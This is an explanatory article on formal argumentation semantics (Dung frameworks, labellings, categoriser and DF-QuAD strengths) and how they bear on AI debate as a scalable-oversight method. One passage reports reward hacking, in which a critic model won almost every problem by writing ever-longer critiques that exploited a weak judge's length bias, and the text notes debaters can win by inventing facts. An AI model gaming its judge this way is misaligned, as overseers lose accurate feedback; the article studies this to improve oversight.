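# How formal argumentation values arguments, and how AI debate protocols reach verdicts

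## What does a judge have to decide when two AI systems debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that a judge could not settle alone. Two systems argue over the answer, and the judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which of them won. Formal argumentation, an older field on the border of logic and computer science, studies which arguments in a dispute a reasonable person may accept once all the objections, and the objections to those objections, have been raised. Both fields have to deal with the fact that a convincing argument may have a good answer that nobody has given yet.

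### The supervision problem

Developers often teach an AI system what they want by having people rate its behaviour and training it to earn high ratings. This works only when people can judge the behaviour. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person can't perform others but can easily recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In still harder tasks, a person can't tell whether a finished answer is good because its flaws are too subtle to spot. One could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers, but its criticism may also be mistaken, and the person may need help to see that too. The paper extends this exchange into a debate in which two systems keep answering each other until a person has heard enough to decide.

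*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the more current example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several plausible options, and good practice includes rules missing from the agent's instructions. For example, a researcher should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the analysis around the most surprising one. Someone who reads only the finished paper sees one striking number and has little chance of telling how the agent found it.

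*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is one of several proposed solutions. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the original paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

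### The basic game

In the original form of the game, two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, after which the judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements and names one winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest naming as winner the agent who "said the most useful true thing". A debate protocol is a set of rules of this kind, covering what the debaters may say, what the judge sees and how the judge picks a winner. The verdict is the judge's decision. A move is one statement by one debater, including each opening answer.

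Each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues centre their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a system trained on many debates should learn that honest answers win, and people could then use its answers without running a debate each time. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical. It might be true for some subjects and judges and false for others.

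In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the game to train a capable Google model on mathematics problems. In the shortest version, the model wrote a solution, a second copy wrote a critique, and a weaker model judged. The resulting system exploited the judge's mistakes less than one trained with the same judge and no critic. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long-winded text. A debater can evidently win without being right, so it matters what the judge *ought* to conclude from a set of arguments, as well as what a particular judge does conclude.

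### Four arguments about a holiday

Irving and colleagues explain their game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look like the better answer. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali looks better again.

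The facts about Alaska, Bali and the passport office stayed the same throughout this exchange. The judge held a sensible opinion after every move and might have felt sure of it each time. But the judge may not have thought about passports after Bob's first move, and may not have known about the faster service after Alice's objection. In the paper, the debate therefore ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

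A full discussion of the trip would include many more points, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasantly warm summers, and the option of Hawaii, which is warm and needs no foreign travel for an American. All the points and counterpoints form a tree too large to show to anyone, and a single debate follows one path through it. "AI Safety via Debate" compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a master's opening move but can count the score at the end, and one game between two strong players is some evidence about whether the opening was sound. The comparison depends on the players being strong, because if Bob had never heard of expedited passports, the debate would have stopped one move earlier, with the opposite result.

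### Arguments as a graph

The standard tool for working out who is ahead in such a dispute comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set out to make precise the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One accuses the other's government of blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, so neither can press the charge without damaging his own side. The accuser then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it, and he wins if the exchange stops there.

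To capture what happened, Dung discarded nearly everything about the arguments, including their wording and their premises. What he kept is an argumentation framework: a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. On paper it is a directed graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The holiday dispute makes a simple chain:

**expedited service → passport too late → Bali → Alaska**

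Someone has to decide where the arrows go. "Bali" stands for "Alaska is not the best choice, because you could go to Bali, which is warmer", and the passport objection attacks the claim that you could go. Although the two destinations are rivals, no arrow runs back from Alaska to Bali, because the bare answer "Alaska" contains no reason against Bali and the judge in the story ranks Bali higher on first hearing. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) use a comparable convention in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, where an arrow between contradictory pieces of evidence runs only from the more credible one to the less credible one.

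Attack and defeat are different things. An attack is an arrow, and it stays in the graph whatever happens later. Defeat is an outcome: an attack defeats its target when the attacking argument itself stands. In the four-argument graph the passport objection still attacks Bali, but it does not defeat Bali, because the expedited service has disposed of it. (Usage varies. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, uses "defeats" for the arrow itself.)

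An argument is defended when something attacks its attacker. The passport objection defends Alaska by attacking Bali. When the defence succeeds, the defended argument becomes acceptable again, which is called reinstatement. Caminada stresses that deciding whether to accept an argument therefore requires checking whether the objections to it have themselves been defeated.

The same ideas are short in symbols. A framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is the set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs, the attacker written first. With A for Alaska, B for Bali, P for the passport objection and E for the expedited service, the holiday dispute is

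*AR* = {A, B, P, E}, *attacks* = {(B, A), (P, B), (E, P)}.

A set S of arguments defends an argument X if, for every Y that attacks X, some Z in S attacks Y. So {P} defends A, because B is the only attacker of A and P attacks B. Likewise, {E} defends B. Nothing attacks E, so every set defends E, including the empty set. A set can defend an argument even if its own members are defeated. In the full graph, {P} still defends A, but E defeats P, so P can't save A from B.

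Working backwards from the newest argument gives the right verdict on Alaska after each move:

| Moves heard | Newest argument | Arguments that stand | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to Alaska | Alaska | stands |
| 2 | Bali is warmer | Bali | defeated |
| 3 | The passport will not arrive in time | Passport objection, Alaska | stands |
| 4 | Expedited service takes two weeks | Expedited service, Bali | defeated |

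In an unbranched chain like this one, the newest argument stands because nothing attacks it. The argument just before it therefore falls, the one before that stands, and so on back to the start, so Alaska stands exactly when the number of moves is odd. A fifth move could reverse the result after four. If the flight leaves in ten days, pointing this out would make the two-week service useless, and Alaska would stand again.

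Speaking last doesn't guarantee a win, though. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice dropping Alaska at the third move and proposing Hawaii instead. They write that Bob should then win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The graph gives the same result. However attractive Hawaii may be, proposing it gives no reason to doubt that the traveller can get to Bali or that Bali is warmer than Alaska, so no arrow reaches the Bali argument and Alaska stays defeated.

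### What the graph leaves open

The example raises the questions of what value each argument should have, given the whole graph, and whether a judge who sees one short exchange will arrive at that value.

In a chain, the value of each argument is easy to find by counting back from the newest one. Real disputes branch and loop. In Dung's example of a quarrel, the two complaints about recognition attack each other, so there is no newest argument to count from until the terrorism charge arrives. To handle such cases, some methods in formal argumentation label each argument accepted, defeated or undecided, while others give it a numerical strength.

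Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, judged that the literature on argumentation frameworks "seems less relevant" to their own model of debate. One of their reasons was that it takes the structure of the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to an underlying world. This objection is fair, because the holiday graph contains no information about whether the two-week passport service exists. If Bob invented it, the arrow from E to P remains, and P stays defeated until somebody adds an argument exposing the invention. A formal valuation therefore cannot show that an answer is true, but it can distinguish bad reasoning about the arguments presented from good reasoning about arguments that are false or incomplete, which can look the same from outside.

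There is also some evidence that the calculation is useful in practice if the graph is built well. Han and colleagues tested how often different methods predicted the recorded outcomes in six collections of real debates and discussions. A language model that read the material directly, without a graph, was right 74.4% of the time. Their own method, which generates arguments from each speaker's standpoint and computes numerical strengths, was right 78.4% of the time. An earlier graph-based method reached at most 65.7%. The recorded outcomes were mostly decisions by audiences, judges or other participants, so these figures measure how well the methods predict verdicts, not whether the verdicts were correct.

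The holiday example already shows what can go wrong in a short exchange, and Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical version of the same problem. In one of their models, the right answer depends on whether the number of certain hidden facts is odd or even, and the judge expects such facts to be rare. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge switches to the opposite answer and is again confident that no more are coming. Kovařík and Carey call such debates unstable because the outcome can remain uncertain until the end. As a rough check, they suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers significantly changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

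The first experiment on AI debate allows such a comparison. Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, six in total, to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with debate if the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Under that rule, the order of play made little difference. The honest program won 90.4% of games when it went second and 87.4% when it went first. Without the rule, it won 81.5% and 67.4%. The judge was therefore less accurate in the version that gave the last speaker a larger advantage, as the check would lead us to expect.

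Unlike pixels, arguments in words can be false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a six-move debate between two copies of a strong AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than two in five verdicts were still wrong after the debate. Hearing a single AI advocate brought no improvement.

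## When is an attacked argument still acceptable?

On a chain of arguments, Dung's definitions give the same answers as counting back from the newest argument, but they also cover disputes that branch or loop. They start from sets of arguments that a reasonable person could hold together, rather than from individual arguments. Researchers call a rule for choosing such sets a semantics, and each set that satisfies the rule an extension.

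### From consistent sets to extensions

The weakest requirement is consistency. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. In the holiday graph, E (the expedited service) attacks P (the passport objection), P attacks B (Bali) and B attacks A (Alaska). The set {A, P} is conflict-free. Someone who held it would say that the traveller should choose Alaska because the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Those claims are consistent, but the person has no answer to E.

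An admissible set is a conflict-free set that defends all its members, so someone who accepts the set can answer every attack on it using only its own arguments. The admissible sets in the holiday graph are the empty set, {E} and {B, E}. {B} is not admissible because it lacks E, which defends B against the passport objection. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend.

Admissibility therefore lets a person accept too little. To deal with this, Dung introduced the characteristic function F, which takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends:

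F(S) = {X ∈ *AR* : S defends X}.

A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S). It is a complete extension when S = F(S), which means that it contains every argument it defends and no others. In the holiday graph, E needs no defence, so F(∅) = {E} and the empty set is not complete. F({E}) = {B, E} and F({B, E}) = {B, E}, so {B, E} is a complete extension, and the only one in this graph.

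Dung proved that if an admissible set S defends an argument X, then S with X added is still admissible, so accepting the arguments a set defends can't introduce a conflict. Suppose adding X did cause a conflict. Then a member of S attacks X, X attacks a member of S, or X attacks itself. In the last two cases, S must contain an argument that attacks X, because S defends both its own members and X. So in every case some member of S attacks X. But S defends X, so S also attacks that member. S would then have contained a conflict before X was added, which is impossible for an admissible set.

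The remaining definitions pick out particular sets:

- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension at all.

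*Strong admissibility revisited* (Caminada and Dunne, 2019) explains why the grounded extension is cautious. An admissible set may contain an argument that defends itself by attacking its own attacker. In a *strongly* admissible set, each argument must be defended by other members, and those members must form a strongly admissible set without it. The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so none of its members depends on a circular defence.

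### Labelling the arguments

*On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* (Caminada, 2006) restates these definitions as rules for labelling a graph. An argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are out, so an argument without attackers is in. An argument is *out* exactly when at least one of its attackers is in. Any other argument is *undecided*, which means it has at least one undecided attacker and none that is in.

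A labelling that obeys these rules everywhere is a complete labelling. We can get one from a complete extension by labelling its members *in*, everything they attack *out*, and the rest *undecided*. Caminada proved that this pairs complete extensions with complete labellings one to one. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling with the most *undecided* arguments, a preferred labelling is one whose set of *in* arguments can't grow, and a stable labelling is one with no *undecided* arguments.

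Anyone with the graph in hand can compute the grounded labelling by a simple procedure:

1. Label in every argument whose attackers are all out. On the first pass, these are the arguments that nothing attacks.
2. Label out every argument that an in argument attacks.
3. Repeat until a pass adds no labels, then mark whatever remains undecided.

On the holiday graph this takes two passes.

| Pass | New "in" labels | New "out" labels | Unlabelled |
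|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, because nothing attacks it | P, because E attacks it | A, B |
| 2 | B, because its only attacker, P, is out | A, because B attacks it | none |

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives the arguments that are in after each pass, first {E} and then {B, E}. Prakken (2018), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Argumentation*, notes that this construction reaches the whole grounded extension if each argument has finitely many attackers.

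Suppose Alice has a second objection to Bali, that every hotel there is full, and Bob has no reply. The first pass now labels the hotel objection and E "in", and P and B "out". The second pass labels Alaska "in". Bob's answer about the passport was good, but Bali is still "out" because one attacker labeled "in" is enough to defeat an argument.

The same procedure applies to Dung's wartime quarrel. Before the charge of terrorism is added, the two complaints about recognition attack each other, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and leaves both undecided. The charge has no attackers and attacks only the second speaker's complaint. Once it is added, the first pass labels the charge in and that complaint out, and the second pass labels the first speaker's complaint in.

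### Three graphs on which the semantics disagree

The choice of semantics starts to matter when attacks form a loop and no argument outside the loop determines which arguments in it are accepted. In the table, a double arrow marks two arguments that attack each other, and semicolons separate alternative labellings.

| Graph | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual attack:** a ⇄ b | a in, b out; a out, b in; a and b undecided | a and b undecided | a in, b out; a out, b in | a in, b out; a out, b in |
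| **Cycle of three:** a → b → c → a | a, b and c undecided | a, b and c undecided | a, b and c undecided | none exists |
| **Shared target:** a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d | a in, b out, c out, d in; a out, b in, c out, d in; all four undecided | all four undecided | a in, b out, c out, d in; a out, b in, c out, d in | a in, b out, c out, d in; a out, b in, c out, d in |

The standard example of mutual attack concerns Richard Nixon. He was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. The grounded labelling leaves both arguments undecided. There are two preferred labellings, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other, so a person who uses preferred semantics still needs a rule for when to accept an argument. A credulous reasoner accepts an argument if at least one preferred labelling accepts it. A sceptical reasoner accepts it only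 if all of them do, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Prakken thinks that a criminal court should reason sceptically about guilt, but that a software agent with two conflicting goals should reason credulously, because pursuing one goal is better than pursuing neither.

In the cycle of three, no argument can be in. If a is in, then b is out, so c is in, but c attacks a. If a is out, its only attacker, c, must be in, which requires b to be out and therefore a to be in. Dung illustrates this with a love triangle in which the first person loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. Whichever two pair off, one would rather be with the person left over. Many researchers had taken the lack of a stable extension as a sign that the formal description was wrong. Dung replied that the description of the triangle is accurate and the problem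 lies in the situation itself.

He also identified how such loops differ from mutual attack: in them, an argument can both indirectly attack and indirectly defend another. An argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. In the cycle of three, a attacks b along one arrow and also defends b along four, by going once round the loop first. Dung calls an argument that does both controversial with respect to the other. If a framework contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before it, all its preferred extensions are stable.

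An argument that attacks itself is the shortest odd cycle, and it too is undecided. If it also attacks another argument that has no other attackers, that argument becomes undecided as well, even though its only attacker defeats itself. This seems to give the self-attacking argument too much weight. Prakken thinks a proper treatment has to look inside the argument to see how it defeats itself, and Dung's graphs leave out that information.

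In the shared-target graph, cautious acceptance under grounded semantics differs from sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. Every preferred labelling accepts either a or b, and either one defeats c, so d is accepted in all of them and a sceptical reasoner accepts it. In the grounded labelling, d is undecided because neither a nor b is in, so nothing defeats c.

### When the choice makes no difference

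Dung proved that all these semantics agree on any framework without an infinite sequence of arguments in which each is attacked by the next. Such a framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when its attack graph has no cycles, because an infinite sequence drawn from finitely many arguments must repeat one.

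The proof uses labels. If the grounded labelling left an argument undecided, that argument would have an undecided attacker, which would have another undecided attacker, and so on forever, contrary to the assumption. So every argument is in or out, and the grounded extension attacks every argument outside itself. Any other complete extension would have to contain the grounded extension and at least one more argument, but the grounded extension attacks every argument that could be added, so there is no other complete extension.

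The holiday graph meets the condition, as does any finite debate in which each move attacks only earlier moves. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Dung's quarrel contains a loop and still has a single complete labelling once the terrorism charge is added.

Even without a loop, whether an argument is acceptable can depend on the choice of semantics if the chain of attacks is infinite. Prakken considers a sequence in which the second argument attacks the first, the third attacks the second, and so on without end. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. But there are two other complete extensions, one containing every odd-numbered argument, including the first, and the other containing every even-numbered one.

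### What it costs to decide

The grounded labelling is cheap to compute when someone has written out the whole graph. Every pass except the last labels at least one new argument, so a graph with *n* arguments needs at most *n* + 1 passes, and each pass only has to check the arrows. The work grows as a polynomial in the size of the graph. (Two players can also test a single argument by exchanging attacks and replies, as in the argument games that logicians have designed for the purpose.)

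Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is harder to decide. Every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so the task is to find an admissible set containing the argument. A proposed set is easy to check for internal conflicts and unanswered attacks. Finding one may take a long search because the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method solves it in general unless P = NP.

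Sceptical acceptance requires the argument to belong to *every* preferred extension, and there may be a great many. Thirty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments, sixty arguments in all, produce 2³⁰ preferred extensions, more than a billion. A single preferred extension that omits the argument shows that it fails the test, but even recognising a preferred extension can be hard. *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* reports that checking whether a proposed set is one is coNP-complete, because the checker has to rule out every larger admissible set. Deciding sceptical acceptance is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many such searches are nested inside one another.

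These results concern the worst case. *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, by Dvořák and Dunne, surveys restrictions on the graph that make the problems easier. One is that the graph has no cycles, because the grounded procedure then also answers the credulous and sceptical questions. All these results assume that the graph has already been constructed.

### Should a reinstated argument recover its force?

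Every semantics described so far allows reinstatement. The philosopher John Horty challenged reinstatement in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). Henry Prakken, whose earlier system was one of those Horty criticized, described Horty's examples and replied to them in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002).

One example uses three arguments about a bird called Tweety: it flies because it is a bird, it does not fly because it is a penguin, and it flies because it is a *magic* penguin. Each argument defeats the one before it, so the labelling rules make the magic penguin argument "in", the penguin argument "out", and the bird argument "in" again. The conclusion that Tweety flies is right, but Horty objects that it flies because of the magic and that being a bird is irrelevant.

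A defender of reinstatement could shrug off a superfluous reason for a true conclusion. Horty's next example blocks that response:

- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

Suppose a new employee works in department X, and the claim about the narrower group prevails in each conflict. The claim about department X then defeats the claim about new employees, which reinstates the claim about employees in general. So this person is concluded to be a millionaire, although the only relevant evidence is that they have at least half a million.

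Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but blames the way the example represents the facts. Being new makes someone an exception to the generalisation about employees, and working in department X does not cancel that exception. The graph should therefore include another argument, that the generalisation doesn't cover new employees, which attacks the millionaire argument directly. Nothing attacks this added argument, so the millionaire argument stays rejected. The argument from department X is still accepted, so the conclusion is that the employee has at least half a million.

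In another of Horty's cases, two arguments defend each other even though a more specific argument defeats each of them. Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are rich, but public defenders are not; Brentwood residents are rich, but renters there are not. The public-defender argument defeats the lawyer argument, and the renter argument defeats the resident argument. But the lawyer and renter arguments also attack each other, as do the resident and public-defender arguments. Every argument therefore has an attacker, and the grounded labelling leaves all four undecided. Prakken again adds the missing exceptions, one for lawyers who are public defenders and one for residents who rent. These defeat both arguments that Larry is rich, so the conclusion that he is not rich stands.

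Prakken keeps reinstatement because it gives the right answer in other cases. Suppose John says that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob, a more credible witness, says that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, says that the suspect did. Since Al's testimony overrules Bob's, it seems reasonable to believe John again. Horty objects only to *direct* reinstatement, where all three arguments clash over their final conclusions. He accepts the indirect kind, where the third argument defeats a step the second relied on, for instance because the observer identified Tweety as a penguin during a blizzard. The holiday example is indirect because the expedited service defeats the claim that the passport will be late. The argument for Bali is then acceptable again for its original reason, that Bali is warmer.

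### Conclusions that float

Horty's *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002) raised a separate objection to sceptical reasoning with preferred semantics. A floating conclusion is one that every extension supports, but by different arguments. In his main example, two dying parents have half a million dollars each, and their child wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht. The child will lose the deposit without an inheritance of at least half a million. The child's brother writes that he will inherit their father's money and the child will inherit their mother's. The child's sister writes that she will inherit their mother's money and the child will inherit their father's. Both siblings have always been reliable.

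The letters contradict each other, so there are two preferred extensions, and in each of them the child inherits half a million. Horty thinks the child may reasonably refuse to rely on that, because at least one sibling is wrong, so both may be, and then the child would get nothing. He asks readers whether the sister's letter, if it arrived after the brother's, should lower their confidence in the inheritance. If it should, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument.

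The shared-target graph raises the same difficulty. Caminada compares two readings of it. In one, a doctor has conflicting arguments about which of two types of bacteria a patient has. Either argument defeats the claim that the patient has no infection, so antibiotics seem justified. In the other, one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says the suspect shot the victim. Either statement would defeat the claim of innocence, but few people would want to send the suspect to prison based on two witnesses who contradict each other. The graphs are identical, so no rule based only on the arrows can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. Caminada infers that examples are a poor way to choose a semantics. He prefers the grounded extension for sceptical purposes because he considers the all-undecided labelling a reasonable position that preferred semantics gives no good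 reason to ignore.

Prakken instead attributes the difference to arguments missing from the graph. When two witnesses contradict each other, the contradiction is a reason to doubt both, so the graph should include an argument attacking each testimony. Once both testimonies are defeated, they no longer support a floating conclusion. In his contrasting example, which uses statistical evidence, a man born in Holland has a Norwegian name and probably likes ice skating whether he is Dutch or Norwegian. The conflict over his nationality casts no doubt on the surveys of either country, so the floating conclusion that he likes ice skating seems sound.

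Horty had already considered a similar change, splitting each sibling's letter into separate claims about the father and the mother. This produces an extra extension in which the child inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion disappears. He called it "wishful formalization", because the person describing the problem adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired output. The complaint partly applies to Prakken too, since one can rescue almost any rule by adding an attack whenever its answer looks wrong. Prakken replies that general principles should govern which attacks are added. Statistics about a narrower group override statistics about a wider one, and contradictory witnesses discredit each other. Both principles are plausible independently of the examples, so they answer the complaint in those cases, but a person still has to recognise which kind of reasoning applies.

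Horty's own alternative also has a drawback. As Prakken describes it, a reasoner builds arguments step by step and drops any that meets an equally strong counterargument. Suppose Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. As a Quaker he is probably a pacifist, and so has no gun; as a Republican he is probably not a pacifist; as a Chicagoan he probably has a gun. The step-by-step reasoner drops the pacifist argument before considering guns, and so concludes that Dixon has one. The grounded labelling leaves the question undecided, because the pacifist argument can still cast doubt on the gun argument even though its own conflict is unresolved. Philosophers call such arguments zombies, neither alive nor quite dead. Prakken criticises Horty's more sceptical method for accepting more than the grounded labelling does.

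The grounded labelling never accepts floating conclusions, so of the two objections, only the one about reinstatement applies to it. Prakken's answer to that objection depends on someone supplying the missing exception. If a debate contained only the three claims about Microsoft, a judge who applied the labels correctly would declare the new employee in department X a millionaire.

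## What changes if arguments have degrees of strength?

Suppose the judge in the holiday debate thinks Bali is 70% likely to be the better choice. None of the three labels can express that. "In" would treat Bali as settled, and "undecided" would put it level with an option the judge thinks is only 30% likely to be better. Under these labels, any unanswered objection also defeats an argument completely, so a rumour that the hotels are full would count against Bali as much as a cancelled flight.

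A gradual semantics gives each argument a number for its strength, usually between 0 and 1, instead of a label such as accepted or rejected. In *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016) mention online debate platforms as an application, because a site with many arguments needs finer distinctions.

### Counting attackers with the categoriser

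Besnard and Hunter proposed one of the simplest gradual rules, the categoriser, in 2001. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) explains that they designed it for trees, with the argument in question at the root and its attackers and defenders on the branches. The strength of an argument *a* is

Cat(*a*) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of *a*'s attackers).

An argument without attackers has strength 1. In the holiday chain, the expedited service gets 1, the passport objection 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, Bali 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67 and Alaska 1/(1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.6. Bali ranks above Alaska, as it does with labels, but the gap is small.

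In other graphs, the categoriser ranks an argument labelled out above one labelled in. In a five-argument example from Bonzon and colleagues, *b* attacks *a* and *c*, which both attack *e*, while *e* attacks *d* and *d* attacks *a*. In the grounded labelling, *b* is in, so *a* and *c* are out, *e* is in and *d* is out. The categoriser gives *d* a strength of 0.65 and *e* only 0.53, even though *e* defeats *d*. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) also finds that the categoriser does not capture acceptance in Dung's sense very well.

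The reversal happens because *e* loses strength to both its attackers even though *b* has defeated them. That would be a serious fault in a debate. If a debater raised ten bad objections to an argument and the opponent decisively answered each one, every objection would still have strength 0.5, and the argument would fall to 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. A single unanswerable objection would lower it only to 0.5.

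### Base scores and the DF-QuAD rule

In the categoriser, every argument starts with the same strength, and only attacks change it. DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", lets arguments start with different strengths and also support one another. Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) because an earlier rule could make the result jump suddenly.

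An argument's base score is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. The score can represent, among other things, the probability of the argument, the certainty of its premises, the votes it has received or the trustworthiness of its source (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*).

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of the attackers, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, into one number:

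*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers.

It combines the supporters into *v*ₛ in the same way. An argument with base score *v*₀ then has the strength

- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters;
- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

Attackers take away a share of the base score, and supporters fill a share of the gap between the base score and 1.

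Suppose Bali has a base score of 0.7. The passport objection (strength 0.5) and the claim that the hotels are full (0.4) attack it, while the point about Bali's nicer beaches (0.3) supports it. The combined attack is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, which exceeds the support by 0.4. Bali's strength is therefore 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.42. If the support had strength 0.8 instead, it would exceed the attack by 0.1, and Bali's strength would be 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.73.

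The formula for combining attackers is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It therefore counts two objections separately even if one just rewords the other, so someone has to remove duplicates before the calculation starts.

When an argument has attackers but no supporters, the rule reduces to multiplying its base score by (1 − *v*) for each attacker. With every base score at 0.5, the holiday chain gives

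- expedited service: 0.5
- passport objection: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- Bali: 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375
- Alaska: 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125

Bali again beats Alaska, but neither reaches 0.5. These strengths are evidently not the probabilities that each destination is the better one, since they add up to less than 1. A judge who has to choose between the two can compare them, whereas a judge who accepts only arguments above 0.5 would accept nothing in the chain, including the expedited service, which nobody has challenged. (In an unfinished debate an argument may also cross such a threshold repeatedly as new arguments arrive, which Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, call oscillation.)

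If every argument has a base score of 1, the strengths match the labels, with 1 for "in" and 0 for "out". The expedited service has strength 1, the passport objection 0, Bali 1 and Alaska 0. The same is true in every finite graph that has only attacks and no cycles. An argument keeps its strength of 1 if all its attackers have strength 0, and drops to 0 if any attacker has strength 1. These are also the conditions for "in" and "out", and applying them from the unattacked arguments onward gives every argument a strength of 1 or 0.

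| Argument | Grounded label | Categoriser | DF-QuAD, base scores 0.5 | DF-QuAD, base scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited service | in | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Passport objection | out | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bali | in | 0.67 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Alaska | out | 0.6 | 0.3125 | 0 |

### Many weak attackers or one strong one?

Because so many rules are possible, researchers compare them by the general principles they satisfy. Amgoud and colleagues state fifteen. Several are hard to object to: an argument without attackers keeps its base score, an attacker with strength 0 does not weaken its target, and, other things being equal, a stronger attacker weakens its target more than a weaker one does. Cases are harder when one argument has more attackers but another has stronger ones.

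Amgoud and colleagues compare two arguments, X and Y, with all base scores at 1. X has two attackers, and an unattacked argument attacks each of them. Y has one attacker, which is unattacked. Quality precedence favours X because Y's attacker is stronger than either of X's. Cardinality precedence favours Y because it has fewer attackers. Compensation allows several weak attackers to balance a strong one exactly. They prove that no semantics can satisfy any two of these principles together, and they design a new rule for each. The table includes their rules for quality and cardinality.

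| Rule | X: two weakened attackers | Y: one unattacked attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded labelling | in | out |
| Rule that counts only the strongest attacker | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Categoriser | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule that puts the number of attackers first | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| DF-QuAD, base scores 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DF-QuAD, base scores 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

In Dung's approach, the quality of attackers matters more than their number, because defeated attackers do no harm, however many there are. DF-QuAD gives the same result when base scores are 1, but when they are 0.5, a third weakened attacker would lower X's strength to 0.21, below Y's.

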